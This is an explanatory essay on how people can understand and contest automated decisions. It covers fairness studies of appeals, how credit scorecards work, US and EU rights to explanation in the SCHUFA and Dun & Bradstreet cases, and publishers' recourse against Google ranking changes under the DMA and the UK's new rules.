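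People in the experiment valued the right to object about equally with and without an explanation, even though a person who doesn't know why the bank refused has little to argue with. The explanation may have mattered little because participants were judging Kim's rights and didn't have to write the objection themselves.

### When the money is real

The main weakness of these studies is that few participants had anything to lose. The Mechanical Turk workers came closest, since they believed for a few minutes that a useful qualification was at stake. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *Perceptions of fairness of algorithmic decision making* (2020), a British experiment on bank loans, spectators decided how much money bankers received. For some spectators, the bank's algorithm also used facts such as postcode and salary, which can hint at a person's sex or ethnicity. The Behavioural Insights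 Team reports that, on average, people moved twice as much money away from banks that used these algorithms. This is better evidence than a slider rating, but the spectators weren't applying for loans themselves.

Ratings of stories can also be a poor guide to how much a decision matters. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, the gap in ratings between good and bad outcomes was about 60 points for adverts and playlists but only 27 for jobs and insurance claims, which matter more. They suggest that people expect trivial decisions to be easy to get right and so rate failures more harshly.

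An appeal described in a story also seems to take no effort. Yurrita Semperena interviewed people who had rented out their homes, and showed them a letter from a system that detects illegal holiday lets. Several thought it unfair that a wrongly accused person should have to contest the accusation, and said officials should catch such errors themselves. A few admitted that they read the information sheet about the algorithm only because the interview required it. Someone like Ben would have to spend an afternoon arguing over $5, and might worry about annoying the people who pay him.

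People who need the money may also put up with a system they think is wrong. On average, the job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 but their willingness to apply to employers who use it at 3.24, and 7.8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. They were answering a survey they could leave at any time, so I expect the gap to be wider among people who need a job to pay rent, though this experiment didn't test that.

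Yurrita Semperena defends scenario studies by citing research in which people reacted in the laboratory much as they do outside it. That research is a fair reason to believe that appeals help and losing hurts, but a much weaker reason to expect an effect of 8 or 22 points to carry over to musicians or writers who get a disappointing payment every month.

### Acceptance without better decisions

Suppose Ben's site adds an appeal form and a clerk who rejects every appeal. Ben might feel better about the site until he used the form. Martin and Waldman's respondents didn't know whether the review board ever overturned anything, but mentioning the board raised their ratings. The job seekers didn't know how well re-review worked either. In the loan experiment, participants rated the procedure about equally fair whether a new person would decide Kim's case or the same system would reconsider it.

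Wang and colleagues cite older research with the same implication. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found in 1990 that a chance to speak raised people's fairness judgements even when it came too late to change the decision. The most direct evidence Wang and colleagues cite is a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate.

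Explanations can reassure people in the same way. Participants who read the explanation of Kim's refusal were more likely to think that the bank treated applicants consistently, although one customer's explanation can't show how the bank treated the others. Explanations also raised ratings most among people who knew least about AI, who are presumably the least able to spot a bad explanation. Both results come from exploratory analyses, so they are weaker evidence than the main findings. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), which used a small loan-approval game, found that players' trust depended on the form of the explanation and on whether it was interactive, neither of which makes an explanation true.

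Some evidence points the other way. Offering an appeal didn't make people accept a program that used race. The impact assessment, which sounds reassuring, lowered the ratings. With either kind of objection, people reading about Kim still rated Kim's voice below zero on average. Job seekers cared more about error rates than about any appeal or audit. So people do respond to bad decisions when they know about them, but here the researchers had told them the error rate or that the program used race. A real applicant facing a hidden score usually knows neither.

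High approval of a hidden measure is weak evidence that its owners are justified in using it. Stone and Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that theorists often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* argues that acceptance matters in its own right, because police and courts lose legitimacy as the public stops trusting them, even if they deserve that trust. But it also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which requires an institution to be competent and to have arrangements that make it do what people rely on it to do. If a site hired a clerk to hear appeals and the clerk rejected them all, the site might gain some trust, but it would be no more trustworthy.

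## What can a person refused a loan find out and correct?

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone a loan must by law tell them why, and the company that supplied their credit record must show it to them and correct its mistakes. In the European Union, they can demand an explanation of the score itself. These rights are much more useful to someone whose record contains an error than to someone who thinks the record is right but the scoring is wrong.

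### From a borrowing record to a refusal

Credit bureaus are companies that collect records of people's borrowing from banks, card issuers, phone companies and others. To build a score, a bureau or lender uses past borrowers' records to work out which facts were linked to default, meaning failure to repay within a set period.

The makers of a traditional credit scorecard sort each characteristic into categories and give every category a *weight of evidence* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*). This is the natural logarithm of the category's share among defaulters divided by its share among people who repaid. Suppose 30% of past defaulters had used more than 80% of their card limit, against 10% of those who repaid. The ratio is 3, so the weight is 1.10. A regression then multiplies the weight by a coefficient, say 0.8, because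 characteristics overlap and counting each in full would count the same money trouble twice. The result, 0.88, is added to the applicant's *log odds* of default, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment.

An invented scorecard for Ana might look like this:

| Characteristic | Ana's record | Adds to log odds | Another answer would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | same for everyone | −2.20 | |
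| Share of card limit used | 85% | +0.88 | −0.20 (80% or less) |
| Late payments in the past year | one | +0.40 | −0.15 (none) |
| Age of oldest account | nine years | −0.25 | +0.30 (under two years) |
| Total | | −1.17 | |

Log odds of −1.17 correspond to a 24% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, so it refuses Ana. Scoring companies usually convert the total to a scale on which higher is better, but the conversion doesn't change who passes.

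Many lenders now use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. A scorecard gives 85% card use the same number of points in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent arrears, while a tree model can treat the two differently. This can improve the forecast, but a fact no longer has a fixed number of points, so there may be no single answer to how much Ana's card balance counted against her.

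FICO, which makes the best-known American credit scores, publishes rough weights for five broad categories, including 35% for payment history, but not the detailed points. Lenders rarely publish their cut-offs. Ana can therefore get her record, and usually her score, without learning that she missed the cut-off by four percentage points.

### Why a good forecast can be wrong about Ana

The earlier comparison of predicted and actual defaults tests a score on groups of borrowers, so it can confirm the score even when some of the records behind it are false.

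Suppose that, under an older and looser cut-off, the lender made loans to 100 people whose records looked exactly like Ana's, and 24 defaulted, as the score predicted. In ten of those records, though, the late payment belonged to somebody else. If the default rate is 25% for the 90 people who really had paid late and 15% for the ten with false entries, the expected number of defaults is 22.5 plus 1.5, or 24. The forecast is right for the whole group because the model was trained on records containing such errors. But the ten would have been approved even under the current cut-off if their records had been correct.

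If Ana is one of the ten, no amount of repayment data will reveal it. Someone has to check her record, and she is the person most likely to know that she never paid late.

Lenders usually see repayment only for the accounts they opened. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this can change the mix of people behind a given record, which can also mislead the model. Suppose loan officers accept heavy card users only when they have large savings, and savings aren't in the model's data. The heavy users who get loans will then repay well, and a model trained on them could rate heavy card use as fairly harmless. A regulator who compared predicted with actual defaults among accepted customers would not find the error.

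### What an American lender has to say

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons in writing or tell her how to get them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains what Regulation B, the rule implementing the Act, requires. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or that her score was too low. It must give the principal reasons, and these must be factors the system actually scored, even if they seem odd. The official commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

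Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must also name the company that supplied it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the person. The lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal, because it may refuse someone with a good score over something the score ignores, such as income.

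Once Ana knows the bureau's name, she can get a free copy of her record and dispute anything in it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify.

The best-known study of how often credit report errors matter was published by the Federal Trade Commission in 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 consumers check their reports from the three national bureaus, and about 26% found at least one error that might affect their score. After disputes, 21% of all participants had at least one report changed, 13% saw their score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. In a 2015 follow-up with 121 people who had not received every correction they asked for, 84 still thought their reports were wrong.

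The participants behind these figures had researchers to guide them, and people on their own may miss errors or give up. A deletion also doesn't show that an entry was false, because the bureau may have deleted it only for lack of verification.

Complaint counts cannot replace a new study. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, but *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for misusing the system. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that in August 2026 the agency said it would stop publishing consumers' accounts of what had happened to them. Without those accounts, outsiders will find it harder to judge the agency's explanation.

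A successful dispute also doesn't reverse the refusal, so Ana would have to apply again with a corrected record. She has no comparable procedure for arguing that 0.88 is too heavy a penalty for using most of her card limit, because American law makes it much easier to contest the data than the way the score weighs it.

Colorado will give applicants somewhat more from 1 January 2027. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that banks there must then disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

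### When the lender can't read its own model

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders must give reasons for refusing a loan whatever technology they use, and may not use a model so complex that they cannot identify those reasons. The agency added that software for explaining such models only approximates them, so lenders must be able to check the approximation.

In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB revoked nearly 70 guidance documents, including the circular and its warning that complexity is no excuse. This did not repeal the Act or Regulation B. Sudjianto and Burakov, writing in October 2026, still describe a rule that a lender's reasons must relate to the factors it actually considered or scored. A lender with an unreadable model therefore has the same duty as before.

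PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported in November that a warning from the Federal Reserve had drawn attention to credit refusals, and that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving examiners a framework for reviewing AI. An examiner can ask a bank how it chooses the reasons it gives for a refusal, which an applicant with a two-line letter can hardly do.

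### Do explanation tools pick the right reasons?

A common way to explain a complex model's refusal is to compare the applicant with someone the lender approved. The software replaces the applicant's characteristics with the approved person's, one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the score. The order of replacement can affect these changes, so the software averages them over all possible orders. The averages, called Shapley values, add up exactly to the difference between the two scores, and the characteristics with the largest values become the reasons for the refusal.

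The reason Ana is given for her refusal can depend on which approved person the software compares her with. If that person also has one late payment but used only half of his card limit, the only reason is her card balance. The scorecard put his risk at 10%, so he passed. If the software instead compares her with someone who used 85% of her limit and never paid late, who passed with a 15% risk, the only reason is Ana's late payment.

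Sudjianto and Burakov also found, using a tree model in a simulation of credit records, that the main reason for a refusal can change with the comparison group, even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency, meaning a badly overdue debt, and had used 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the delinquency was the largest reason. Compared with those who had passed with more similar delinquency histories, and who had used 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use was the largest. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't settle which group to use, since the methods it describes include comparison with people at or slightly above the passing score and comparison with all applicants.

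A fact with a large share may still have told the lender little it didn't already know. Sudjianto and Burakov propose a separate measure of how much a fact adds. If people with otherwise identical records default 10% of the time, and knowing the applicant's card use raises the figure to 20%, the odds go up by a factor of 2.25, which counts as 0.81 units of evidence. If a record contains the same delinquency twice, either entry adds nothing once the lender knows the other, although the delinquency itself matters a great deal. Sudjianto and Burakov don't propose using this measure to choose the reasons in refusal letters, which have to explain the score.

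Testing which explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model did, may not settle such disagreements. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test deletes the stated reason and measures how far the score moves, while another keeps only the stated reason and measures how much of the score remains.

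Suppose a short credit record lists one unpaid phone bill twice, once from the phone company and once from a debt collector, and a model estimates a 20% risk of default. Deleting the phone company's entry leaves the risk at 20%, because the collector's entry remains, while deleting the short history lowers it to 16%. The deletion test therefore ranks "short credit history" as the stronger reason. The other test measures the risk from each item by itself, which is 16% for the phone company's entry and 8% for the short history, so it ranks the unpaid bill higher.

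Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that these have to be justified by the explanation's purpose. They examine a procedure proposed by a US bank, which chooses reasons by average Shapley share. The form of refusal notices and the law behind them support some of the procedure's choices, but its mathematics can't justify the rest. Because these choices are open, it is hard to say how often explanation tools get the reasons right, since any percentage would depend on the test. A lender also has some room to pick reasons that are awkward to dispute, which they mention as a known risk of explanations produced after the fact.

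If the letter leads with the late payment, Ana will probably check her record and find the mistake, but if it mentions only her card balance, she may not.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with some exceptions. If a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

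It was unclear whether this bound the credit bureau that calculated a score or the bank that refused the loan. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, had refused to tell a woman who was denied a loan which factors and weights produced her score, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. If that was correct, only the bank had to explain the score, and it didn't know the formula.

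The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that a credit bureau's automated calculation of a probability can itself be an automated decision if it is decisive for somebody else's choice, such as whether to grant a loan (summarised by the law firm Heuking, 2026). The bureau then has to meet the GDPR's requirements itself.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

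On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on what such a bureau must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more.

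Dun & Bradstreet gave CK only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The score suggested very good credit standing, but the phone company had acted on the opposite assessment. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing further. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went to court again.

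The Viennese court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need at a minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answers. The Viennese court thought that without all this information, a company could give a false explanation and nobody would know.

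The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand, but it didn't adopt the list. It based this entitlement on the right to contest an automated decision, which is hard to use without knowing how the decision was made. The company has to explain its system even if the system is complex. A complex formula alone would not be enough, and neither would a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK has to be able to tell which of her data the company used and how. The national court might find it sufficient for the company to say how far different data would have changed the result.

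This is more than American law requires, since a US lender can name a factor without saying how it counted. Because of the word "actually", Dun & Bradstreet must also explain to CK how it arrived at the bad assessment that the phone company received, and why that differed from the good score it reported to her. But she may understand the explanation without being able to verify it, and the judgment gives her no direct right to the other customers' scores that the expert thought necessary.

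Under the second half of the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held this incompatible with the GDPR because national law can't fix the result of the weighing in advance. The arrangement resembles Lazar's private explanation to the public's representatives, except that here an individual starts the process.

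The process can be slow. In a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg ruled more than five years after the Austrian decision, then returned the case to Vienna.

### Three explanations of one refusal

Ana's refusal shows why the form of an explanation matters. Suppose the late payment in her record belongs to a stranger with a similar name.

An American lender could send Ana two reason codes, "balances too high compared with credit limits" and "recent late payment". She recognises the first, but the second surprises her, so she asks for her record, finds the stranger's payment and disputes it. The codes don't show how much either fact counted, but she doesn't need to know that to dispute the payment.

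The lender could instead describe a change that would have reversed the result: "We would have approved you if you had used no more than 80% of your card limit." This is correct, since the change lowers Ana's risk from 24% to 10%, and it gives her a definite target, which the codes don't. Ana pays off part of the balance, applies again and gets the loan. The false entry stays in her record and may lead to her next application being refused. The lender could also have truthfully said that it would have approved her without the late payment, because her risk would have been 15%. The Court of Justice allows this kind of explanation, but a company with several true explanations can leave out the one that would expose its mistake.

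The full formula adds the numbers in Ana's table to get *z* and converts the total to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = −2.20 + 0.88 + 0.40 − 0.25 = −1.17, so *p* = 24%.

With the formula and the table of her values, which is roughly what the Viennese expert asked for, Ana can repeat the calculation, see that a late payment counted against her, and find both changes that would have got her the loan. She couldn't do this with the formula alone, because she wouldn't know which values the lender had used. If the lender used a thousand decision trees, even a complete printout would be no use to her, and the Court's objection to formulas fits that sort of case best. Ana's scorecard has only three lines, so the formula with her values filled in is the best of the three explanations.

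### Germany opens the score

The European rulings led Germany to rewrite its rules. The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), which implements an EU directive on consumer lending, added Section 37a to the country's data protection act. The section, in force since 20 November 2026, conditionally exempts credit scoring from the GDPR's general right not to be subject to automated decisions. Scores may not draw on a person's name, sex, age, address, social media data, bank account payments or sensitive data such as health. The data must be shown to be relevant by a recognised statistical method.

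On request, the company that made the score must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weights of those that influenced the score most, how informative the score is, and who received it. The applicant can contest a decision based on the score and have a human decide. The required disclosures are close to the expert's list in CK's case, but don't include the full formula.

SCHUFA replaced its score in March 2026. According to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, the old method used 250 criteria. The new one uses twelve, each of which adds points to a total between 100 and 999. The law firm PwC Legal notes that people can in principle reproduce their own score. They also see the same score as companies, whereas SCHUFA used to send consumers a "basic score" that was different from the one it gave businesses.

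In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA says that about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have taken up its new, transparent score. It expects about 50% to do so by the end of 2026 and allows a transition until the end of 2028. Until then, a person refused a loan may look up the new score even though the bank did not use it.

The German consumer federation vzbv, in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), analysed complaints that people brought to advice centres between March and May. One man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts got 695 points. Others objected to losing points for moving house or switching bank to save fees, and one asked what his home had to do with his finances. These people could see a criterion and dispute whether it belonged in the score, which was much harder when SCHUFA used 250 unpublished criteria.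 To justify deducting points for a move, SCHUFA would need evidence beyond the table of points that people who move house repay less reliably.

Other cases were about correcting mistakes. One person wrote to SCHUFA in early April asking for information and a correction, and had heard nothing by 3 May. Another could correct the record of how long he had lived at his address only by paying for an official certificate. The new ban on address data may prevent disputes like his, if it also covers how long someone has lived at an address. vzbv selected striking cases and says that they can't show how common such problems are.

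Openness also helps only those who look. A survey that Fiedler (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Score* found that most Germans had never checked their score.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores are high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document their systems and allow for human oversight. These duties help regulators and lenders more directly than applicants. The Act also has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. The legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could help determine the scope of that right.

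The European Union has postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), which gives scoring companies a reason to leave an old model unchanged.

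## What can a publisher do when Google ranks it lower?

Unlike an American refused credit, a publisher that Google ranks lower usually gets no reasons and can't check the record behind the decision. If a Google employee penalised the site, Google notifies the publisher, which can request a review. If the algorithm lowered it, the publisher can only change its pages and wait. New British rules will require Google to announce some changes in advance and consider some complaints, but they won't entitle a publisher to have an algorithmic drop explained or reversed.

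### How a position becomes income

Publishers, meaning anyone who puts content on the web, earn money from the visitors Google sends them, through adverts, subscriptions or sales. Google doesn't pay them for listing their pages, so their earnings depend heavily on where they rank in the results.

In its 2017 decision against Google over shopping results, the European Commission found that the top unpaid result got about 35% of clicks on unpaid results. The ten results on the first page got about 95%, and the first result on the second page got about 1%. Moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. Suppose the site that pays Ana, Ben and Chloe gets all its readers from one search, ranks first for it and earns $100 a month. If it slips to third, it has about $50 to divide, and Ana's share falls from $50 to about $25, even though her articles are as useful as before and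 her score is correct.

Google's original method was public. In a 1998 paper its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described PageRank, which treats a link as a vote. A vote is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score, and a page splits its vote equally among the pages it links to:

PR(page) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × (the sum of PR(T) / C(T) over every page T that links to it)

C(T) is the number of links on page T, and *d*, usually 0.85, limits how much of a score can come from links. Suppose a newspaper links to a hospital and a blog, the blog links only to the hospital, and the hospital links only to the newspaper. The hospital scores 1.19, the newspaper 1.16 and the blog 0.64. The newspaper and the blog each have one incoming link, but the newspaper scores higher because it gets the hospital's whole vote, while the blog gets half of the newspaper's.

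With a list of links, the blogger could repeat this calculation and learn that she needs a link from the hospital. People who sold links could do the same, and a market in links soon developed.

Google now combines PageRank with many other signals, most of them undisclosed, and with machine-learning systems such as BERT, a language model it added to Search in 2019. In 2016 it stopped showing the public any page's PageRank. The blogger can look up her average position and clicks in Search Console, Google's free reporting tool for site owners, but she can't see a score or the reason for it.

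### Signals that Google had played down

In 2019 Gary Illyes, a Google search analyst, publicly dismissed the theory that Google ranks pages by how often people click on them or how long they stay. Four years later Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, testified in the US government's monopoly case against the company. He described Navboost, a system that uses 13 months of users' clicks to help rank pages, as one of Google's important signals. Publishers could have learned more from Google's public guide to Search than from Illyes, because the guide included a general statement that the company uses data on how people interact with results.

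In May 2024 about 2,500 pages of Google's internal documentation became public by mistake. They list some 14,000 attributes that Google's systems can store about pages, sites and links. One is called "siteAuthority", although Google's representatives had denied that it scores the authority of whole websites. Others refer to visits recorded by Google's browser, Chrome. Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information. The warning is fair, because a list of stored attributes doesn't show which ones affect ranking, or by how much. Nayak's testimony is better evidence, because he was under oath and knew how the system worked.

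A publisher that relied on what Google's staff said might have spent money on the wrong improvements. It also couldn't have learned by experiment which improvements worked, because if it had rewritten its headlines and risen two places, the cause might equally have been a Google update or a rival's broken site.

### A fall by algorithm and a fall by hand

Google changes its ranking systems constantly and announces a broad "core update" a few times a year. A site that ranks lower after a core update hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, since Google may rate other pages higher than before. A *manual action* is a penalty that a human reviewer at Google applies to a site for breaking Google's policies. The owner gets a message in Search Console and can remove the offending pages and send Google a reconsideration request.

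The manual actions that publishers have fought hardest fall under Google's site reputation abuse policy, introduced in March 2024. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that the policy targets outside content placed on an established site so that it benefits from the site's standing in search. For example, a voucher company might rent a section of a newspaper's website. Google regards this as spam, and it fits the definition of gaming because the vouchers rank higher without being any better. Publishers reply that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary sources of income, and that a manual action could remove either from search almost overnight.

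The European Commission took up publishers' complaint about Google's anti-spam policy. On 13 November 2025, it opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest online platforms, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. The Act requires Google to rank publishers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports the Commission's view that the policy appeared to affect a legitimate way for publishers to earn money. A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

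Google partly gave way, and since 30 August 2026 its manual actions under this policy have not affected searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). A manual action can therefore lower the newspaper's voucher pages for a reader in Belfast but not for one in Dublin. The Commission welcomed the change and will keep monitoring it, according to InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

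The European publishers may have gained less than it seems. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own. The voucher pages would then no longer benefit from the newspaper's standing and might rank about as low as they would have under a penalty. Google hasn't said how long this takes or what a site owner would notice while it happens. The publisher can still ask Google to reconsider the manual action, and Google has added mediation for owners of eligible sites who remain dissatisfied.

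### Britain's fair ranking requirement

In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct there. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 17 June 2026 sets out the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement. The requirement covers unpaid results shown to anyone in the UK, including those inside Google's AI answers. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply.

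A publisher's rights will depend on how it lost its place:

| What Google did | Warning or notice | What the publisher can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made an everyday adjustment to the algorithm | None | Improve its pages |
| Made a significant change that publishers can't act on | 15 business days | Tell Google how the change harms a market |
| Made a change that publishers can act on | 30 business days | Adapt, or tell Google how the change harms a market |
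| Lowered the site by manual action | Message in Search Console | Ask Google to reconsider, normally with an answer in 14 business days |
| Removed the site from the index by hand | Message in Search Console | Ask Google to reconsider, or use a separate dispute settlement process |

The CMA would expect Google to give longer notice of changes that publishers can prepare for. In 2026 Google announced a rule against sites that tamper with the browser's back button, and gave publishers two months to remove the offending code. The CMA would expect at least 30 business days, about six weeks, for a change like that. A February 2026 update to Discover, Google's personalised feed of articles, changed how it uses a site's country to pick locally relevant content. Publishers can't change where they are based in response, so such changes need only 15 business days' notice. Some publishers had asked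 for three to six months before major changes. Google replied that delays would leave British users with worse results and more exposure to spam.

Google must also rank by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It may not consider whether a publisher advertises with Google, has other contracts with it, has enforced legal rights against it, or has kept its work out of Google's AI. It must apply the same criteria to its own services as to equivalent services from other companies.

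A publisher would find it hard to prove that Google had broken these rules. Suppose 200 British publishers withdraw their work from AI answers, and 120 of them (60%) fall in the ordinary results over the next three months, while 400 (40%) of the 1,000 publishers that stayed in also fall. The difference would deserve an investigation, but it wouldn't prove retaliation, because the publishers that withdrew might mostly be news sites, and an update might have lowered news sites in general. Only Google, or someone with access to its data, can make this comparison, because each publisher sees only its own fall, which looks the same whether or not it withdrew.

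Trainline, Skyscanner and a few other firms therefore asked the CMA to tie "objective" to standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA (2026) answers in its statement of reasons, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, that the word's plain meaning is clear enough. That seems optimistic, because its examples of proper criteria are relevance, quality and the user's context. Google could apply the same measure of quality to every site even if the sites disagreed about whether it measures quality.

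The CMA had also proposed that an independent third party examine Google's ranking processes at the outset. Several publishers' groups supported this, but Google called it unnecessary and offered to run its own audit under the CMA's supervision. The CMA dropped the independent audit "in the first instance". It will instead require an implementation plan, then compliance reports every six months in the first year and normally once a year after that. It can still commission outside experts if it has concerns.

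### The argument over disclosure

Publishers told the CMA that they needed information specific enough to identify the main factors behind a ranking and estimate how a change would affect their traffic. Google answered that it already publishes a great deal. It asked the CMA to exempt from disclosure anything that could help people manipulate results, as well as "proxy signals", the measurable stand-ins it uses to calculate a score. People do buy and sell links to raise rankings, so the fear of manipulation has a basis, but this trade doesn't show how much manipulation secrecy prevents.

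The CMA largely agreed with Google. Under its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, Google must publish its ranking criteria and policies in enough detail for publishers to understand how it makes decisions and to spot possible discrimination. Before changing a key criterion, Google must state the aim but need not disclose the proxy signals. It can also withhold information that could lead to manipulation, and commercial information whose release might significantly harm its legitimate interests.

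Suppose Google doubles the weight it gives clicks, which it treats as a proxy for satisfaction. It could announce that it will "better reward pages that people find satisfying" without mentioning clicks. The announcement would be true, but a publisher wouldn't learn from it that dull headlines now hurt its ranking twice as much. Navboost, which became widely known only through a trial, seems like the sort of detail that Google could continue to keep private.

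Google must also tell the CMA when it leaves something out to protect its commercial interests, and explain why. The notes don't require this when Google withholds information to prevent manipulation, so Google may have a reason to cite manipulation instead. The CMA can still use its formal powers to demand the information, but it would have to know what to ask for. Lazar's idea that companies could explain sensitive methods privately to the public's representatives would work better if Google had to report both kinds of omission.

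The European Union strikes a similar balance. A 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users requires search engines to describe publicly the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. It doesn't require them to disclose algorithms, or information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a plan to simplify its digital rules.

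### Complaining about a fall

Suppose the site that pays Ana, Ben and Chloe drops from first to third after an update, below a rival that copies its articles. Under the British rules, it can tell Google that the update distorts a UK market, such as the one for home-repair advice, in a way that doesn't reflect the update's stated purpose. The CMA's notes exclude feedback that solely concerns one publisher's position relative to another's, so the site can't use this process to complain only that it now ranks below the copier. The notes also exclude feedback that attacks the purpose of the change.

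Google had argued that it would otherwise have to log every complaint about any change in ranking. This is a serious objection, since every update lowers some pages, and their owners will often think Google made a mistake. The objection is weaker when the dispute is about a fact, such as whether the site or the copier published an article first. That has a definite answer, just as whether Ana paid a bill late does, and Google could correct errors of that kind without reopening the question of which article is better.

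Google must pass publishers' complaints to the regulator, the CMA, only if at least 50 different publishers send feedback about the same change within 30 business days of the end of its rollout. Google then has another 15 business days to pass on the details, by which time the change may have been fully in place for nine weeks. Several publishers had asked the CMA to look at lost traffic and revenue instead of the number of complaints, but the CMA adopted the threshold of 50, a figure that came from Google.

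The CMA counts brands and sites owned by one company separately, so a group with 50 websites could reach the threshold of 50 complaints alone. Forty-nine independent bloggers would not reach it, however large their losses. The CMA may also take up a change with fewer complaints. In either case, it expects to discuss with Google how to reduce the harm, without questioning the purpose of the change.

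Separate dispute settlement is available only to publishers that Google has manually removed from its index, the store of pages from which it draws results. Several publishers wanted it for anyone with an unresolved complaint or a large financial loss. If the first result on the second page gets about 1% of clicks, a site that a reviewer moves there from first place loses about 97% of its visitors. Because the site is still in the index, it can only ask Google to reconsider. The CMA suggests that Google could meet the duty by extending its existing DMA scheme to Britain.

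Leaving Google isn't realistic either, because more than nine in ten British searches take place there. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, criticised the CMA's draft rules and predicted that they would have only marginal effects. It cited research that EU measures covering Google Search and Chrome had reduced their market shares by less than 2% (KGI, 2026). If that prediction is right, publishers would have to rely on the complaints process for a long time.

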